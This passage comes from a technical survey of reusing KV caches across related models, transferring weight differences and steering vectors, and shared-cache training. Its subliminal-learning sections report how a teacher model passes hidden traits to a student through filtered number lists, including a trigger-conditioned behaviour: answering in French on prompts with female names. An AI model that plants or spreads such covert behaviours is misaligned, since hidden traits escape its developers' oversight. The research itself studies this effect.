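| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek's sibling | 0.527 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.484 | 0.353 |

Using the sibling's cache lowered the score by 6 percent on HotpotQA and 2 percent on Qasper, while using the base model's lowered it by 13 and 15 percent. These are better estimates of what an agent loses when it reuses a related model's cache of a long document. It is a little surprising that another company's model was a better sender than the receiver's own ancestor. Perhaps this is because DeepSeek's model, like the receiver, was trained to answer questions and the base model was not. This explanation is tentative, because the order reversed when the sender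 encoded blocks separately without repair.

The same benchmark also pairs Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has the same brand, architecture and tokenizer but, according to Shi and colleagues, came from a different pretraining run. With position alignment, the Coder model's caches lowered the receiver's F1 by 0.165 on Qasper, 0.183 on MultiFieldQA and 0.214 on HotpotQA. With other cache-repair methods, the drop reached 0.320.

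On HotpotQA, the documents raise this receiver's score by 0.316, and its own separately encoded blocks recover only about 0.03 of that gain. A further drop of 0.214 would leave it far below its score with no documents, so using the foreign cache seems to have been worse than using none. The estimate is rough because the Coder test used only 100 questions per dataset.

This is the clearest evidence so far that compatibility follows lineage rather than the model's brand or shape. But it comes from a single pair of models, and its interpretation depends on the account of how Alibaba trained the Coder model. The previous generation, Qwen2.5-Coder, came from continued pretraining. If Qwen3-Coder did too, the result would show how far a descendant can drift, and we would have less evidence about models with no common ancestor.

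### Reuse across model updates

Some developers already reuse caches directly on a very small scale. In reinforcement learning, a model writes long answers while a separate program updates its weights. Recomputing the cache after every update wastes time, so the new weights can continue from the old weights' cache. *PipelineRL* (2025) tested this with up to 32 updates during a 2,048-token answer. With the old cache, the model's output distribution was only slightly further from that of the latest weights than with a recomputed cache. The developer of *Motif 3* (2026) also kept old caches during training.

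In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the developers made the opposite choice and recomputed old caches after each update, because reusing them shifted the model's next-token predictions. The model worked as an agent over many turns, and a single task could last through several updates. It also combines attention with another kind of layer that keeps its own memory, so task length may not be the whole reason.

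A public release changes the weights much more than a few training steps do. Tao and colleagues tested four of these releases, giving each new model the previous version's cache. For three of them, the developer had post-trained the same model further. DeepSeek, for example, released V4-Flash in April 2026 and Flash-0731 about three months later, with the same architecture and size. The fourth was the update from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to its Instruct-2507 version.

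The main task was to look up the value for one key in a long text. The text contained key-value records such as "yet:vector", about one for every 16 tokens, mixed with filler sentences. There were 192 questions at each text length. At 32,000 tokens, a text held about 2,000 records.

An accuracy score can hide what reuse does to individual answers. At 32,000 tokens, Flash-0731 answered 49 of the 192 questions correctly from its own cache. With V4-Flash's cache, 13 of those 49 became wrong, while 24 of the other 143 became right. The total therefore rose to 49 − 13 + 24 = 60. Tao and colleagues call the share of correct answers that reuse breaks the harmful flip rate:

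$$\text{harmful flip rate}=100\times\frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong}}{\text{correct answers from the receiver's own cache}}=100\times\frac{13}{49}\approx 26.5\ \text{percent}.$$

The table gives the same breakdown for all four updates, with the counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Update at 32,000 tokens | Correct from own cache | Broken by reuse | Repaired by reuse | Correct with reuse | Harmful flip rate |
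|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 188 | 1 | 1 | 188 | 0.53% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 166 | 7 | 15 | 174 | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 49 | 13 | 24 | 60 | 26.53% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 106 | 83 | 2 | 25 | 78.30% |

Flash-0731 presumably gained because V4-Flash's cache made the records easier to find. V4-Flash was better at this task than Flash-0731, its successor, and answered 107 of the 192 questions by itself.

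Qwen's sender scored zero at every length because it began each response with visible reasoning and hit its eight-token limit before reaching an answer. Yet at 512 tokens, the receiver got 80 percent of the answers right from this sender's cache, compared with 88 percent from its own. A sender's score is therefore a poor guide to what its cache contains.

Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval preserve correct answers more reliably. The results broadly fit this, since the two best come from models with 552 and 750 billion parameters and the worst from one with 30.5 billion. But the four updates also differ in maker, architecture and cache format. The amount of post-training may matter more than size, and the experiment did not measure how far each update moved the weights.

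The V4.1-Flash result held up well at much greater lengths. At 512,000 tokens, Flash-1017 got 61 percent right from its predecessor's cache and 66 percent from its own. A linear translator that Tao and colleagues fitted between the two versions reduced the score to 40 percent. Translation should have helped if the two models used different coordinates, so they seem to have kept very nearly the same ones.

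### Useful answers and faithful answers

Reading another model's cache can change how a receiver behaves, and can even make it do better than it does with its own. The most extreme case in the experiments by Tao and colleagues is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the pretrained model from which V4-Flash descends. The prompt told the model to return only the value, but with its own cache the base model usually restated the question, and it scored zero. With V4-Flash's cache and no change to its weights, it got 91 percent of the answers right at 2,000 tokens.

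At the first position of the answer, the correct token had a median rank of 18,508 in the vocabulary when the base model used its own cache and 2 when it used V4-Flash's, so the base model had not simply run out of room to answer. V4-Flash's cache contained the results of processing both the instruction and the records, since both came before the question. A cache carries some of the sender's way of responding to a document along with the document's content.

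To measure such changes directly, Tao and colleagues defined Functional Cache Divergence. It compares the two distributions from the start of this section by way of their average, $m_j=(p_j+q_j)/2$:

$$\text{FCD}_j=\frac{50}{\ln 2}\left[\text{KL}(p_j\,\|\,m_j)+\text{KL}(q_j\,\|\,m_j)\right],\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p(i)\ln\frac{p(i)}{m(i)}.$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 100 if they have no token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The receiver gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it reads its own cache, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it reads the sender's. The average is 0.75 and 0.25, the two KL terms are about 0.072 and 0.054, and the divergence is about 9. The receiver would choose the same token either way, so an accuracy score would not show the change.

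For the update from V4-Flash to Flash-0731, mean divergence on the lookup task rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000, but on ordinary web documents it stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at every length. A plausible reason, according to Tao and colleagues, is that grammar, topic and nearby words all help predict the next word of a normal text, while only the cached record shows that "yet" goes with "vector". Longer lists also contain more wrong records that the receiver could confuse with the right one.

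High divergence shows that a cache has changed the receiver's behaviour, but the answers still have to be checked to see whether the change was for the better. At 32,000 tokens, mean divergence was 66 for answers that reuse turned from right to wrong and 63 for those it turned from wrong to right. It was 10 where the receiver was right both times.

The same update had mixed results on more natural questions. F1, here on a scale of 100, fell from 69.3 to 66.3 on HotpotQA and from 61.7 to 54.7 on 2WikiMQA, which also requires several facts per answer. It barely changed on MultiFieldQA. On these three sets, reuse produced the first token two to five times as fast as prefill. On a fourth set, with texts of about 1,700 tokens, reuse was slower because loading the cache took longer than recomputing it.

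Some of the lost points come from harmless changes. When asked which of two bands was still together, Flash-0731 answered "Switchfoot" from its own cache. From V4-Flash's cache, it added that the band is still together, and the extra words cut its F1 score from 1.00 to 0.40. In another case, the receiver made a real mistake, placing the death of a politician's father in St. Louis, which the text connects with the son, instead of Washington. Both kinds of change can occur after an identical first token, so checking only the first token would overstate how faithful reuse is. On MultiFieldQA, the first tokens agreed in 87.5 percent of cases, but the full answers agreed in only 41 percent.

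Tao and colleagues also traced where the differences arise inside the receiver. They measured the error in layer 37's attention output as a squared difference relative to the normal output. When only that layer's cache came from the sender, the median error was 0.019. When the layer had its own cache but received hidden states from a run that had used the sender's cache in earlier layers, the error was 0.473. Nearly all of the error therefore came from the earlier layers, which also explains why a late repair can fail. Restoring the receiver's own cache in layers 36 to 42 fixed only one of four broken answers.

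### Pairs from different publishers

In all four updates, the sender and receiver came from the same company, as they did in most of the KVShareArena pairs. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of agents from separate developers. It used five pairs of fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. In one pair, a Llama derivative from Arcee AI sent caches to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

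The task was also closer to communication, because the sender read a document without knowing the question and the receiver got the question without the document. KVComm then passed on the sender's keys and values from 30, 50 or 70 percent of the layers. It selected the layers that received the most attention from the question's tokens, with a preference for middle layers in some model families, and a single example was enough to make the selection. The receiver could attend to the document only in the selected layers.

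Four further tests used the same model as both sender and receiver, so any loss must come from leaving out layers, not from a difference in weights. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA with 70 percent of the layers. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, give the cache's benefit as a share of the benefit of reading the text.

| Sender and receiver | No document | Full text | Sender's cache | Benefit kept | Same-model control |
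|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 88% | 91% |
| EvolCodeLlama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 142% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-abliterated to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3B | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Uncensored to Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 70% | 108% |
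| falcon3-ultraset to Falcon3-7B-Instruct-abliterated | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 62% | 69% |

In three of the five pairs, the fine-tuned models did nearly as well as the control. The Falcon pair, for example, kept only 62 percent of the benefit, but two copies of one Falcon model kept only 69 percent, so most of that loss came from the missing layers. The Qwen pair, by contrast, does seem to have lost a good deal because its models have different weights. The pair from Arcee AI and DeepSeek did better relative to its control on HotpotQA than on MultiFieldQA, where it kept 69 percent of the benefit and its control kept 94.

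Two of the percentages are above 100, so in those cases the receiver did better with a cache than with the text. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that a sender may contribute abilities that the receiver lacks, or that using fewer layers helps the receiver focus on what matters. The first explanation cannot apply to the Qwen control, because its sender and receiver are the same model. Either way, reading the full text is not an upper limit, and a high score in this table does not show that the receiver behaved as it would have with the text.

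Sending too few layers can also do harm. With only 30 percent of the layers, the Qwen pair scored 0.02, below its score with no document.

### Why the losses differ so much

On HotpotQA, most of DroidSpeak's receivers lost over half their score, Qwen3-8B lost 6 or 13 percent depending on the sender, and Flash-0731 lost about 4 percent. Part of this difference probably comes from which model processed the question. In DroidSpeak's test of direct reuse, the receiver generated its answer from the sender's cache of the entire prompt, so the weaker model had processed both the documents and the question. In the other experiments, the receiver processed the question with its own weights and could then use it to find relevant information in the cache. The choice of sender matters too. DroidSpeak's senders were always worse at the task than its receivers, whereas V4-Flash was better than its successor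 at finding records.

How well Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 reads another model's cache can depend heavily on the task. With position alignment, a cache from its Thinking sibling lowered its F1 by no more than 0.035 on any of the three question sets. With a cache from the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed 83 of the 106 lookups it had otherwise got right at 32,000 tokens. The senders were different, so this is not a clean comparison, but the lookup task also tolerates much less distortion. A receiver can often answer a question about an article from any of several sentences or from general knowledge, so a slightly distorted cache may still be good enough. A receiver looking up an arbitrary record has no other source for the answer. The loss also grew with length, from 7 percentage points of lookup accuracy at 512 tokens to 42 at 32,000.

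Wrong positions can ruin a cache even when the weights are identical. Shi, Zheng and Lou had one copy of Qwen3-8B read some documents and write a note, then gave the note's cache to a second copy. The second copy did worse than it would have with no information. After the software corrected the positions, the second copy scored almost as well as if it had read the note itself. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from deleting outdated records from a cache and moving the remaining entries up. When the keys were adjusted to the new positions, accuracy on questions about the earlier facts changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. A poor result from uncorrected reuse is therefore weak evidence against a shared lineage.

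The baselines also differ. KVShareArena measures its 0.008 against separately encoded blocks, KVComm compares its scores with reading the full text, and Flash-0731's losses are relative to a normal prefill. That last comparison also includes some noise from the software. When Tao and colleagues saved Flash-0731's own cache and loaded it again, its HotpotQA score fell by 1 point. Loading the predecessor's cache instead lowered the score by another 2 points, so a third of the 3-point loss did not come from the update.

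Together, the experiments support a weaker version of the first claim. Models with a common ancestor, even those from different publishers, can usually get useful information from each other's caches without a translator, while a model with the same shape but a separate pretraining run probably cannot. Zhou and colleagues, who also transferred caches directly between related models, warn that similar internal states do not guarantee the same answers. None of these experiments shows how to predict how much is lost from the family tree or the weights alone, so an operator who wants to reuse caches directly still has to test the particular sender and receiver, in that direction, on the intended task and at the intended length.

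## Adapters, weight differences and traits that pass between siblings

Researchers transferred weight changes between related models before they tried transferring KV caches. These transfers are another test of shared coordinates, because a weight change has its intended effect only if each number in it modifies a weight with the same role in the new model.

### Merging and chat vectors

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained one and called the result a model soup. Ilharco and colleagues followed in 2023 with task arithmetic. They defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

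$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{pretrained}}.$$

Adding the vector to a related model can give it the skill, and subtracting the vector can remove it. Two task vectors interfere where they push the same weight in opposite directions, and later methods such as TIES-Merging and DARE reduce this interference. However, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* that most merging methods still assume all the vectors come from one pretrained model. Sweeney's merging experiment showed how badly averaging fails when the models' coordinates don't match.

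Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used a weight difference to avoid the cost of full post-training in a new language. They started from a derivative that had gone through continued pretraining (CP) in that language and added the difference between the original developer's chat and base models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{CP}}+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

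The derivative and the chat model can come from different companies. MediaTek, for example, made Breeze-7B from Mistral-7B by continued pretraining in Traditional Chinese. Huang and colleagues added half of Mistral's chat vector to Breeze, leaving out the embedding and output layers because the vocabularies differed in size. GPT-4 graded the resulting model's answers to 80 translated questions at an average of 7.77 out of 10, compared with 7.34 for MediaTek's own instruct version.

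The size of the added vector matters. With the full vector, a Chinese derivative of Llama answered in Chinese for only 21 percent of a set of safety prompts. Halving the vector fixed this but cut the model's instruction-following score from 7.07 to 4.61. Fine-tuning on Chinese examples first and then adding half the vector avoided both problems.

Developers still use the method. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens, mostly text in Cantonese or about Hong Kong, and then added Alibaba's chat vectors, a step that needed no training. On a Hong Kong benchmark, the merged 8-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points higher than Alibaba's own chat model. The merged 30-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points lower than the model that supplied its vector, and it had trouble stopping in about 4 percent of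 its responses on the English part. The merged models also largely kept the reasoning language of Alibaba's models. On a sample question in Cantonese, the 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, so Cheng and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning in Cantonese.

Both groups did fairly little continued pretraining. Huang and colleagues built a Traditional Chinese corpus of 3.1 billion tokens, while the Japanese Swallow project used 200 billion. Their success is therefore weak evidence about heavily retrained derivatives.

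### How close the two models must be

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Llama 3.0 8B from those of its Instruct version and added the difference to the base Llama 3.1 8B. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose only from 19.3 to 29.9, far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 50.3. But Llama 3.0 Instruct scored only 28.8 on MATH, so the transfer delivered about as much skill as the older model had. The transfer could hardly have worked if Meta had pretrained Llama 3.1 8B from new random weights, so the two versions probably share an ancestor.

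Language skills moved the same way. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised the newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The Sinhala score fell slightly because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned older model.

They also ran a test on OLMo 2 7B, whose developer published checkpoints from throughout its training. They fine-tuned five of these checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the weight differences from some checkpoints to others. Without fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the difference from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier raised its score to 77.1, above the 75.5 it reached when fine-tuned directly. With the difference from a checkpoint about two-thirds of the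 way through the main pretraining stage, it scored 17.3. All five checkpoints come from one training run, so common descent is not enough for a transfer to work when much pretraining separates two models.

A LoRA adapter is a weight difference in compact form. To move one to a sibling, a developer computes $W'+BA$ instead of $W+BA$, where $W$ is the original model's weight matrix and $W'$ is the sibling's. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes PortLLM, which does this when a company updates the base model behind its services. In the tests, every updated model did worse with the old adapter than the original model had, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of update.

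*LoRA-X* (2025) reduces this dependence by design in image generators. It restricts the adapter to directions that the base model's weights already use, which closely related versions are likely to share. An adapter trained this way on Stable Diffusion XL could be used on SSD-1B, a distilled version of that model, without retraining. In another transfer between Stable Diffusion versions, the restricted adapter reproduced the style it was trained on, but an ordinary LoRA adapter did not.

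### Steering vectors and autoencoders

A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) moved such vectors from a derivative to its parent. They fine-tuned a model with LoRA to prefer a particular animal, then averaged the difference between its hidden states and the original model's. Adding this average to the original model's hidden states made the original express the preference much more often, without changing its weights.

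Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* by copying feed-forward layer outputs from a fine-tuned model into the unmodified one. Copying these outputs at many of the earlier tokens gave the unmodified model the preference, but copying them at the last token before the answer did not. Both experiments used a light LoRA derivative and its parent, which is about the easiest case.

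Sparse autoencoders can lose much of their accuracy on a more distantly related model, as Sweeney's did on Qwen2.5-Math. Reusing one on an ordinary chat version should be easier, because the model's coordinates stay in place, but researchers should measure the reconstruction error first.

### Subliminal learning

All these methods require someone to move weights or internal states deliberately. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes between related models through text that seems to have nothing to do with it.

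*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves cats, and then continues short lists of numbers. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A student, which starts from the same model but never receives the system prompt, trains on the remaining lists. When Feng and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on 25,800 lists, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time.

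The effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student have different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million lists from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

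Traits other than simple preferences can pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent, compared with 95 percent for the teacher. In another test, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A model trained on the outputs of another company's model could therefore acquire a hidden behaviour if both have the same base.

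### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a common starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training moves the teacher by $\Delta$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on some unrelated input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

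$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{T}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{T}\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

For any unrelated input, the student's step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's, unless training left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. Even then, the step doesn't point away from the teacher's.

For example, a model might have two weights and output their sum on the unrelated input. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 1, so the teacher's output also rises by 1. With $\eta=0.1$, both of the student's weights rise by 0.1, which gives it a tenth of the teacher's change plus an irrelevant change in the second weight.

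If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's. The gap between their outputs then also reflects every other difference between the two models, so the student's step may move it toward the teacher's trait or away from it.

The theorem covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that moving the teacher further at first makes the signal clearer, but can reduce the share of the change that a student recovers over many steps. Researchers have studied longer training with small networks that classify handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which the teacher learns to classify the digits and the student trains only to match some of the teacher's extra, otherwise unused outputs on random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step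 Setting* (2026), students trained this way classified 55 percent of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Their updates pointed in a helpful direction on 78 percent of steps, but the alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075.

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student responding alike to training, so it doesn't directly test whether they can use each other's caches. Suppose someone reordered the student's internal coordinates and flipped some of their signs, adjusting the weights so that its outputs stayed the same. Gradient descent would make equivalent changes in the new coordinates, so the student would still acquire the teacher's trait, but it couldn't use the teacher's cache.

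### What carries the trait

In the number experiments, the teacher usually has a system prompt instead of new weights, so the theorem does not apply directly. Blank and colleagues suggest that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, which makes the teacher favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it produces, through accidental connections in its weights. On this account, a student with the same connections can learn to match the numbers by acquiring a similar vector, and the preference for cats comes with it. When they removed the vector from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

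They also tested whether a model's own steering vector for a trait helped it predict text from another model with that trait. Its own vectors made OLMo-3-7B-Instruct worse at predicting number lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vectors helped in every setting when the two models were the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea of accidental connections. Adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student made the effect stronger, presumably because they then shared more of these connections.

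Having the same weights does not guarantee transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from system-prompted teachers in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the student's system prompt. One student named its target animal, the wolf, in 50 percent of answers with the training prompt and 13 percent with an empty one.

Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, though it had almost no effect with 25,800. This contradicts Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, which they drew because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

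### Transfer without a common base

The clearest exceptions to the same-base rule come from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). The paper compares many students trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal with control students trained on lists from a model without that preference. The table gives the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

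| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does occur without a common base, but it is usually weak. In Pythia, even starting separate pretraining runs from the same random weights seems to help. The OLMo models in the same study had no such advantage, so this may not hold generally.

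The gap between related and unrelated models can disappear when the student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

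Ordinary language can also carry traits between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that different student models pick up traits hidden in selected preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. In some similar datasets, the text probably contains hints. Feng and colleagues rechecked supposedly neutral answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. A second AI filter rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained words such as "reverence" and "grace", but only 2 percent of the others. Any student that understands the language could learn from such hints, even if it is unrelated to the teacher.

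### Aligning unrelated models

Researchers have also tried to move weight differences between models with no common ancestor. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by aligning the leading singular directions of their weights. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) instead matches the two models' activations on the same inputs.

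The method of Son and colleagues, BiCo, aligns both sides of each weight matrix. It runs a few examples of the task through both models and fits one rotation, $R_{\text{in}}$, that matches the inputs to a layer. A second rotation, $R_{\text{out}}$, matches the gradients at the layer's output, which indicate how changes there would affect the loss. The converted weight difference is

$$\hat{\tau}_B=R_{\text{out}}^{T}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}.$$

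Son and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers. With two that had the same architecture but separate pretraining data, adding the weight difference without alignment lowered average accuracy over eight tasks by 8 points. Adding it after finding the best reordering of units raised accuracy by 1.6 points. BiCo raised it by 17.8 points with five examples per class, and fine-tuning the target model directly raised it by 30.7.

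The table compares these results with transfers between close relatives. The last column gives the gain from the transferred difference as a share of the gain from the target's own fine-tuning.

| Transfer | Target before | With transferred difference | With own fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late OLMo 2 checkpoint to the last one | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 116% |
| Last OLMo 2 checkpoint to the late one | 64.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 75% |
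| Llama 3.0 to 3.1, average of six benchmarks | 46.7 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 75% |
| Unrelated image models, no alignment | 62.2 | 54.2 | 92.9 | −26% |
| Unrelated image models, BiCo | 62.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 | 58% |
| Unrelated image models of different widths, BiCo | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 54% |

Close relatives kept at least three-quarters of the benefit with plain addition, while unrelated models kept a little over half after alignment. The comparison is rough because the language models and image classifiers had different tasks. Meta also changed its post-training between Llama versions, so part of the shortfall in that case comes from the older recipe.

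Son and colleagues' evidence on language models is more limited. They used BiCo to move a weight difference from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on T5-Large's internal states. With 50 examples, BiCo raised average accuracy from 54.7 to 67.0 percent, while T5-Large fine-tuned on all the data reached 86.8. With 200 examples, BiCo's advantage over the unmodified model shrank from 12 points to 5.

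## The cost of staying compatible and of bridging two lineages

Two models with a common ancestor are roughly compatible without extra work. Engineers can also make models compatible by training them to share a cache format from the start or by building a translator between finished models. The easier these methods are, the less a common ancestor matters.

### Training models to read one shared cache

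Ordinary fine-tuning changes both how a model writes its KV cache and how it reads one. Woo, Kil and colleagues (2026), in *ICaRus*, separate the two jobs. One copy of the base model, the "logical encoder", only writes keys and values. A second copy, the "logical decoder", reads them and predicts the next token. Training works as follows:

1. Each training text goes into both copies.
2. The encoder, whose weights stay frozen, computes the keys and values.
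3. The decoder computes its own queries but attends to the encoder's keys and values.
4. The error in the decoder's predictions updates a LoRA adapter in the decoder and nothing else.

A mathematics model and a coding model trained this way both read the base model's cache, so a server needs only one cache per prompt. Sharing the cache raised throughput by up to 3.8 times in a workflow with eight specialised models.

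However, every token of the answer also needs keys and values from the encoder, so the base model has to keep running while the specialised model generates the answer. This doubles the computation per token but increases the delay much less, because decoding is limited mainly by reading weights and caches from memory, and the two copies share all their weights except the adapter.

Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, avoid the double computation by using the frozen base model only for the prompt. For a prompt $X$ and a target answer $Y$, the base model writes a cache $C_{\text{base}}$, which training treats as a constant. Full fine-tuning then adjusts the second copy's weights $\theta$ to minimise

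$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},C_{\text{base}};\theta).$$

The specialised model trains on the usual next-token objective, except that it learns to answer from the base model's cache instead of its own. It computes its own keys and values for the answer. When another specialised model takes over, the base model processes the new text and extends the shared cache.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the average of two benchmarks.

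| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.0 | 33.3 | 58.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, separate caches | 60.6 | 47.0 | 89.0 |
| ICaRus, shared cache | 59.1 | 46.1 | 88.3 |
| PrefillShare, shared cache | 60.4 | 47.0 | 89.6 |

PrefillShare lost almost no accuracy, and on Llama-3.1-70B it stayed within about a point of full fine-tuning on all six benchmarks. ICaRus lost between 0.7 and 1.5 points, perhaps because its LoRA adapter has less room to learn. The special training is necessary, though. As an ordinarily fine-tuned model had to use more of the base model's cache, its accuracy on school mathematics problems eventually collapsed. DroidSpeak's large losses came from a similar setup.

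The specialised models can't change how they process the prompt. A model fine-tuned on medical text, for instance, can't learn to encode a medical term differently, only to make better use of the base model's encoding. These benchmarks hardly test that limit, because their problems are short and the training examples for Llama were at most 1,024 tokens long. Performance might suffer more when the task is to find facts in a long document.

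Some of the reported speedup comes from sources other than compatible caches. In one test, PrefillShare raised throughput by 79 percent at one level of load, even though the agents' prompts shared only 0.2 percent of their text. Most of that gain came from letting any processor run prefill for any model.

Both methods still depend on common ancestry, because every specialised model begins as a copy of the module whose cache it will read. They make sibling models reliably compatible, but developers have to choose the same checkpoint before they start training. Separate companies would have to agree on one explicitly, which a de facto standard was supposed to make unnecessary. The many existing derivatives would need retraining.

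### A linear map between model sizes

A translator can connect models that have already been trained. The simplest kind is a linear map, which is most naturally used between models of different sizes in the same family. These models usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but their weights are trained separately.

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, fit such a map without any gradient training. They run both models on the same 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and keep every fourth token, about 128,000 in total. For each receiver layer, they select the sender layers that predict it best. They also undo the rotation that encodes each key's position, so that the map does not depend on where a token stood in the text. If $X$ holds the sender's numbers, one row per token, and $Y$ holds the receiver's numbers for one head,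 both with their averages subtracted, the map is

$$W=(X^{T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}Y .$$

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the solution stable when the sender's layers are similar to one another. When each token has a single value, the map multiplies the sender's value $x$ by $w=\sum xy/(\sum x^2+\lambda)$ to predict the receiver's value $y$. If the sender's values for two tokens are −1 and 1, the receiver's are −2.1 and 1.9, and $\lambda=0.01$, then $w$ is 4/2.01, or about 1.99.

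After fitting, the software applies $W$ to a new cache, adds back the receiver's averages, and rotates the keys to the receiver's positions. Fitting each pair took 47 to 87 minutes on eight H100 processors, and each map takes up 4 to 12 gigabytes. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, translating a 32,000-token cache took 0.28 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for a new prefill.

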